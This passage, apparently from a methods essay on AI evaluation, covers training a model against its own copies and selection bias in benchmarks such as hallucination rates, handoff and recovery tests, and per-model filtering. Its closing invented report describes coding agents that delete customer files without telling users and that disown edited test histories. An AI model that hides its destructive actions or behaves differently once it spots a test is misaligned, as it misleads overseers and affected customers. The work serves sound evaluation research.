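Oesterheld and colleagues, who released the original dataset in 2024, found that models with higher capability scores tended to favour evidential answers and one-boxing. Better reasoning may lead models to this preference, but they may also have picked it up from online discussions, where one-boxing is popular.

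### Training a model against its own copies

Training can shift these attitudes. In an experiment reported in August 2026, researchers trained Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas in which the other player was another instance of Kimi with the same prompt. In the basic version, each copy gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1.

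The researchers wrote 32 such dilemmas about subjects such as rival market stalls and fishing boats. Kimi answered each one 16 times. Each answer's score was its average result against the other 15, and training reinforced answers that scored above the group's average and weakened those below it.

Suppose k of the n answers in a group cooperate. The scores are

$$\text{cooperate: }\frac{(k-1)-(n-k)}{n-1}\qquad\text{defect: }\frac{2k}{n-1}$$

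A defecting answer scores (n + 1)/(n − 1) more than a cooperating one, whatever k is. When 12 of 16 answers cooperate, a cooperating answer scores 0.47 and a defecting answer 1.6. The group's average is 0.75, so training weakens cooperation and reinforces defection. This continues even though the average score equals the share of answers that cooperate, so it falls to zero when all of them defect.

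This happens because each answer gets credit only for its own points. If Kimi becomes one percentage point more likely to cooperate, each copy loses 0.01 points on average through its own choice and gains 0.02 through the other copy's. The policy scores more overall, but the grading counts only the loss, because it compares answers within a group whose other choices are already fixed. Training would not push a model that always cooperated towards defecting, because its groups would contain no defecting answers to reinforce. Always cooperating is therefore weakly but not strongly ratifiable, like one-boxing.

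After 70 training steps, Kimi's answers about decision theory had changed as well as its moves. It chose causal decision theory 3.4 times as often as before when asked to name the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers changed from matching only evidential decision theory to matching only causal decision theory, and two changed the other way. The change had spread beyond the training problems, since only three of those 24 questions were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while seven involved a predictor. Kimi still answered just under 90% of the capability questions correctly, which suggests it had not simply become confused about the theories.

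Telling a model that its opponent has the same weights doesn't fully determine what evidential theory recommends. Each copy chooses independently, with the same probability of cooperating. If the model knew that this probability was exactly 0.5, its own choice would be no evidence about the other copy's, and evidential theory would recommend defecting too. The choice is evidence only to the extent that the model is unsure how likely it is to cooperate. Evaluators who use such dilemmas to distinguish the theories should therefore specify how the copies' answers are produced and what the model knows about its own tendencies.

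The researchers designed the dilemmas to make the effect easy to observe. They have no good estimate of its size in ordinary training, where success may depend much less on this kind of reasoning. A developer that trains models in groups could look for the effect by asking the attitude questions before and after training, and by measuring the models' actual choices in dilemmas not used in training.

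## Comparing systems that reach the scenario at different rates

In Newcomb's problem, a benchmark that gives every agent the same box contents can rank the agents in the wrong order, because an agent's policy affects what the boxes would contain. A benchmark can similarly misrank ordinary systems, with no predictor involved, if one system gets into trouble far more often than the other.

### When the ranking reverses

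Suppose a company is choosing between two delivery robots, A and B. The hazard is being in the road when a car approaches, and a robot fails if it doesn't get out of the way in time.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Reach probability per delivery | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Conditional failure rate | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Failures per 100,000 deliveries | 5 | 100 |

An evaluator who puts each robot in the road 1,000 times will count about 500 failures by A and 100 by B, which makes A look five times worse. In use, B fails 20 times as often as A because it enters the road 100 times as often.

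The forced test becomes more relevant if something other than the robots' own choices puts them in the road. Say roadworks do this to both robots with an extra probability e per delivery. The two failure rates are then equal when

$$0.5\,(0.0001+e)=0.1\,(0.01+e)$$

which gives e = 0.00095/0.4 = 0.002375, or about once in 420 deliveries. If roadworks push the robots into the road once in 1,000 deliveries, A fails 55 times per 100,000 deliveries and B 110 times. At once in 100, A fails 505 times and B only 200. In general, if r is the reach probability and f the conditional failure rate, the break-even is

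$$e^*=\frac{r_B f_B-r_A f_A}{f_A-f_B}$$

A's reach probability hardly affects the break-even. If A had never entered the road in 10,000 trial deliveries, the evaluator would know only that its reach probability is probably below 0.0003. Using that bound would move the break-even only to about once in 470. Halving B's reach probability to 0.005 would have a much larger effect, moving the break-even to about once in 890.

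The calculation assumes that each robot handles the hazard equally well whether its own behaviour or an outsider led to it, and that outsiders force the hazard on both robots equally often. The second assumption fails if an attacker targets the robot that is easier to harm, or if drivers take advantage of a careful vehicle. The evaluator then needs a separate rate of outsider-forced hazards for each robot.

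### Comparing only the hazards that arose naturally

An evaluator who distrusts constructed states might instead compare the robots' performance in hazards they entered on their own. Suppose, with new numbers, that half of all deliveries are hard because they cross busy streets, and the other half are easy. Once in the road, each robot fails on 50% of hard deliveries and 10% of easy ones. A enters the road only on hard deliveries, while B enters it on every delivery.

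| Deliveries | A in the road | A fails | B in the road | B fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hard | 500 | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| 500 easy | 0 | 0 | 500 | 50 |
| Total | 500 | 250 (50%) | 1,000 | 300 (30%) |

The two robots are equally good at getting out of the road on any given delivery. B's conditional failure rate is 30%, compared with 50% for A, only because B's hazards include 500 easy ones that A avoided. B fails more often overall, so the conditional rates are also misleading about which robot does better in use.

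The mistake is to condition on a result of the system's own behaviour. Each robot's behaviour affected which deliveries were included in its average, so the two averages cover different deliveries. Running more deliveries would make both averages more precise but would not bring them closer together.

### Principal stratification

Medical researchers have the same problem when they study how a treatment affects patients' quality of life and some patients die before anyone can measure it. The survivors in the two treatment groups may be different kinds of patient. Frangakis and Rubin (2002), in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference*, argue that standard adjustments for such events after treatment do not estimate causal effects. They instead propose grouping patients by whether they would survive under each treatment. The treatment a patient actually receives cannot change this group,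 or principal stratum, so comparing treatments within one stratum compares patients of the same kind.

Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, gives an invented example.

| Stratum | Share of patients | Quality of life if treated | Quality of life if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive either way | 20% | 900 | 700 |
| Survive only if treated | 40% | 600 | – |
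| Survive only if untreated | 20% | – | 800 |
| Die either way | 20% | – | – |

Treated survivors average 700, because two thirds of them come from the stratum with a score of 600. Untreated survivors average 750. The treatment therefore seems to lower quality of life by 50 points, although it raises quality of life by 200 points in the only stratum where scores exist both with and without treatment.

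In the robot example, entering the road plays the role of surviving. Hard deliveries are the stratum in which both robots enter the road, and easy deliveries are the stratum in which only B does. The robots' skill at getting out can be compared on the hard deliveries, where both fail 50% of the time.

Finding the strata is harder if the evaluator doesn't know which deliveries are hard. A common assumption is monotonicity, which here means that B enters the road on every delivery where A does. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) shows that the size of each stratum can be calculated under this assumption. A was in the road on 500 of 1,000 deliveries and B on all 1,000, so both were in the road on 500 and only B on the other 500. However, *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021) points out that monotonicity is not enough to calculate the effect. Any number of B's 300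 failures could have happened on the 500 shared deliveries, so B's failure rate there is between 0% and 60%. B could be anywhere from 50 percentage points better than A to 10 points worse.

Further assumptions narrow the range, but if they are false, the range can exclude the true value. In Rubin's example, the range for the treatment effect is −200 to 200 without them. Assuming monotonicity, and that patients who survive either way are the healthier ones, narrows it to between −50 and 0. Both assumptions are false, and the true effect of 200 is outside the narrower range.

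If the evaluator knows how busy each route is, a better remedy is to compare the robots on equally busy routes. Both then fail 50% of the time on the hard ones. This relies on an assumption called principal ignorability, which *Evaluating and Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Truncation by Death* (2025) uses to estimate outcomes for patients who would survive under either treatment from those of observed survivors with the same characteristics. Here, the assumption is that among equally busy routes, the ones where A entered the road are no more dangerous for B than the others. The measure of difficulty must not depend on what the robots did, so traffic counts from before the test are suitable but the time a robot took to finish the delivery is not.

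Evaluators of AI systems also have two advantages over doctors. First, they can give both systems the same task, whereas a patient gets only one treatment. If nothing in the simulation is random, running each system once on a task is enough to identify the task's stratum. If behaviour is random, evaluators can run each task many times and give it the same weight in both systems' averages. Second, they can create the hazard on easy deliveries, where A never produces it, whereas doctors cannot measure the quality of life of a patient who has died. If the constructed hazards are realistic, both robots would fail 30% of the time in a forced test on all 1,000 deliveries.

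Without such a test, the easy deliveries are no evidence of A's skill. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, prove a similar result for programs that may decline to classify an input. We can compare how well such programs would do if they had to answer every time, provided that each program has some chance of answering every input and the test data are independent of its training. If a program always declines certain inputs, the answers it would have given could be arbitrarily bad.

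Some statisticians doubt that the shared stratum is worth estimating. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* objects that nobody knows exactly who belongs to it, that it may be tiny or empty, and that estimating it requires assumptions no real experiment could disprove. Pearl (2011), in *Principal Stratification*, also questions the approach's conceptual basis. For AI systems, repeated runs on the same tasks remove part of the first objection, but the stratum may still be tiny or empty. With the reach probabilities from the original example, both robots would enter the road on at most one delivery in 10,000. Comparing the robots only on those deliveries could show which is more skilled there, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which one to buy.

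### Published rates with different denominators

Tests of factual knowledge often report rates of this kind. A language model that doesn't know an answer can say so or guess. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, asked models 6,000 difficult questions and defined the hallucination rate as the share of incorrect answers among all responses that were not fully correct. The denominator therefore depends on how much the model knows. Multiplying a model's rate by its share of responses that were not fully correct gives the share of all questions it answered incorrectly.

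| Model | Responses not fully correct | Hallucination rate | Incorrect answers among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 84% | 26% | 22% |
| Grok 4 | 61% | 64% | 39% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 61% | 81% | 49% |

The order is the same in both columns, but GPT-5's rate falls from about three times Claude 4.5 Haiku's to a little over twice. The order could reverse with other models. A model that knew 90% of the answers and guessed half of the rest would have a hallucination rate of 50%, but only 5% of its answers would be incorrect. Jackson and colleagues avoid this problem in their main ranking by subtracting incorrect from correct answers and dividing by the number of questions.

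The hallucination rates also don't show which model is more cautious about the same question. Claude 4.5 Haiku's denominator probably includes many questions that GPT-5 answered correctly. Comparing the models only on questions that neither got right would come closer to comparing their caution. *KGHaluBench* (2026) partly does this by comparing two models that each described 38.8% of its test subjects correctly. Llama-3.1-8B hallucinated on 30.0% of all subjects and Gemma-2-9B on 58.7%. Their denominators are the same size but may contain different subjects.

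*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) has the clearest reporting. It gives eleven models the same 817 questions and reports each model's error rate on the questions it answers, the share of questions it answers, and the product of the two, which is the error rate over all questions. These correspond to the conditional failure rate, the reach probability and the failures per run. Readers can use whichever figure suits their purpose.

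The problem arises with coding agents when one model takes over from another. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) had one model start a programming task and another finish it. If the first model finishes before the planned switch, there is no handover, so which tasks remain depends on the first model's behaviour. The researchers compared four ways of passing on the work, using only tasks where the switch took place under all four, and scored each model working alone on the same tasks. They also set the switch points separately for each level of difficulty, because models tend to finish easy tasks sooner.

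Their results show why the matching was necessary. Working alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 60.7% of the tasks that remained when it was the starting model, but 54.6% of those that remained when Claude Opus 4.7 started. Without matching, readers could have mistaken this difference of about six percentage points for an effect of the handover.

Records of ordinary use can also mislead because people choose which model to use. If programmers save their hardest problems for one model, its logged scores will be lower. Jin and Syrgkanis prove in *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) that a small experiment with randomly assigned models, combined with replays of each model on stored conversations, is enough to correct for this. The ordinary logs then only make the estimate more precise.

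### The same scenario can be more foreign to one model

Giving every model the same starting state prevents this kind of selection, but the state may be much closer to one model's usual behaviour than to another's. Suppose two models would each stop 60% of the time after a lapse of their own. In the test, both always stop if they recognise that someone else wrote the history. One recognises it in 80% of runs and the other in 10%. Their measured rates of stopping are

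0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 92% and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 64%

although they would behave identically after a real lapse.

Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes a benchmark that starts every model from failed attempts by a weaker model, gpt-4o-mini. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best score on the original tasks, 34.8%, but came third at recovery. GPT-5 came first at recovery, though it scored only 20.2% on the original tasks. This suggests that the usual score is a poor guide to recovery, but GPT-5 and gpt-4o-mini are both from OpenAI and may work in similar ways. That similarity can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did much worse than its o4-mini.

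The average score fell from 26.3% to 11.2%, but part of this fall may be unrelated to recovery, because the tasks that gpt-4o-mini failed are probably harder than the rest. A fair baseline would be each model's score on those same tasks from a clean start.

A ranking of models may also depend on whether the test places errors in the model's own output or presents them as coming from outside. *Self-Correction Bench* found that most models corrected errors less often in their own output, and that the size of the gap varied between models.

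The best check is to test every model on histories from several models. If the ranking stays the same whichever model wrote the history, familiarity is unlikely to explain it. The evaluator can also build a separate version of the test for each model from that model's own writing. This makes the histories equally familiar but less alike in content, so reporting both results is useful.

### Filtering the test items separately for each model

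Wang and colleagues kept only the preference questions that a given model answered consistently, and they warn that this makes their results for different models not directly comparable. For example, suppose two models each detect 60% of insertions on questions where they have a strong preference and 20% on the others. If the filter leaves the first model with 300 strong-preference questions and 350 others, and the second with 300 and 50, their overall detection rates would be 38% and 54%, even though they are equally good on each kind of question.

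Using only the questions that pass the filter for every model solves this, but may leave very few questions. If eight models each kept a random half of 1,527 questions, only about six would be common to all of them. Wang and colleagues' experiment with fixed conversations avoids both problems because every model received the same conversations.

Filtering can also favour some models when all models get the same items. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, chose grammar questions that had tricked a panel of models from five developers, and some of those models also appear in its ranking. To check for bias, it rescored the models on questions that qualified without a given developer's panel model. On the questions that qualified without their own developer's model, OpenAI's models scored 0.014 lower and Google's 0.022 higher, both within the sampling noise of 0.03 to 0.04. The paper still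 advises caution about the scores of the panel models and closely related models.

### A sample report

In an invented example, a software company wants to replace its coding agent and is worried about accidental deletions of customers' files. A run fails if the agent finishes its work without telling the user about the deletion.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Forecast how often the old and the new agent will leave a deletion unreported, and compare how they respond if something else causes one. |
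| Source of the history | Each agent's own work on the task, in a sandbox. The evaluator changed one deletion command so that it named the customer's live folder. |
| State class | With a threshold of 1 in 1,000 tasks, on-policy for the old agent and off-policy for the new one. |
| Hand-over point | Immediately after the deletion, with all tools and the message to the user still available. |
| Reach estimate | 20,000 ordinary tasks per agent. Old: 24 deletions, or 1.2 per 1,000 tasks (95% interval 0.8 to 1.8). New: none, for an upper 95% bound of 0.15 per 1,000. |
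| Conditional failure rate | One run per agent on each of 400 tasks. Old: 48 failures, 12% (95% interval 9% to 16%). New: 120 failures, 30% (26% to 35%). |
| Control for selection | The evaluator drew 430 tasks in advance and excluded 30 for both agents, because at least one agent never issued a deletion command. |
| Control for solvability | An engineer who took over at the same point reported the deletion in all 20 tasks tried. |
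| Control for the edit | After a similar edit that deleted only a temporary file, both agents finished their tasks as often as without an edit. |
| Control for recognition | Asked afterwards, the old agent disowned 9% of the edited histories and the new one 31%. In the runs where they accepted the history, they failed 12% and 31% of the time. |
| Comparison with natural cases | The old agent failed to report 4 of its 24 natural deletions, 17% (95% interval 7% to 36%), which is compatible with 12%. The new agent had no natural cases. |
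| Claim | On tasks like those sampled, the old agent will leave about 14 deletions unreported per 100,000 tasks and the new one probably no more than about 5. The new agent is worse at reporting a deletion once it has happened. If outside causes, such as mislabelled folders, add deletions more often than about once in 1,250 to 1,800 tasks, the new agent will leave more of them unreported. This range reflects only the uncertainty about the new agent's reach probability. The new agent's figures also assume that it would treat a natural deletion like a constructed one, which the test could not check. |
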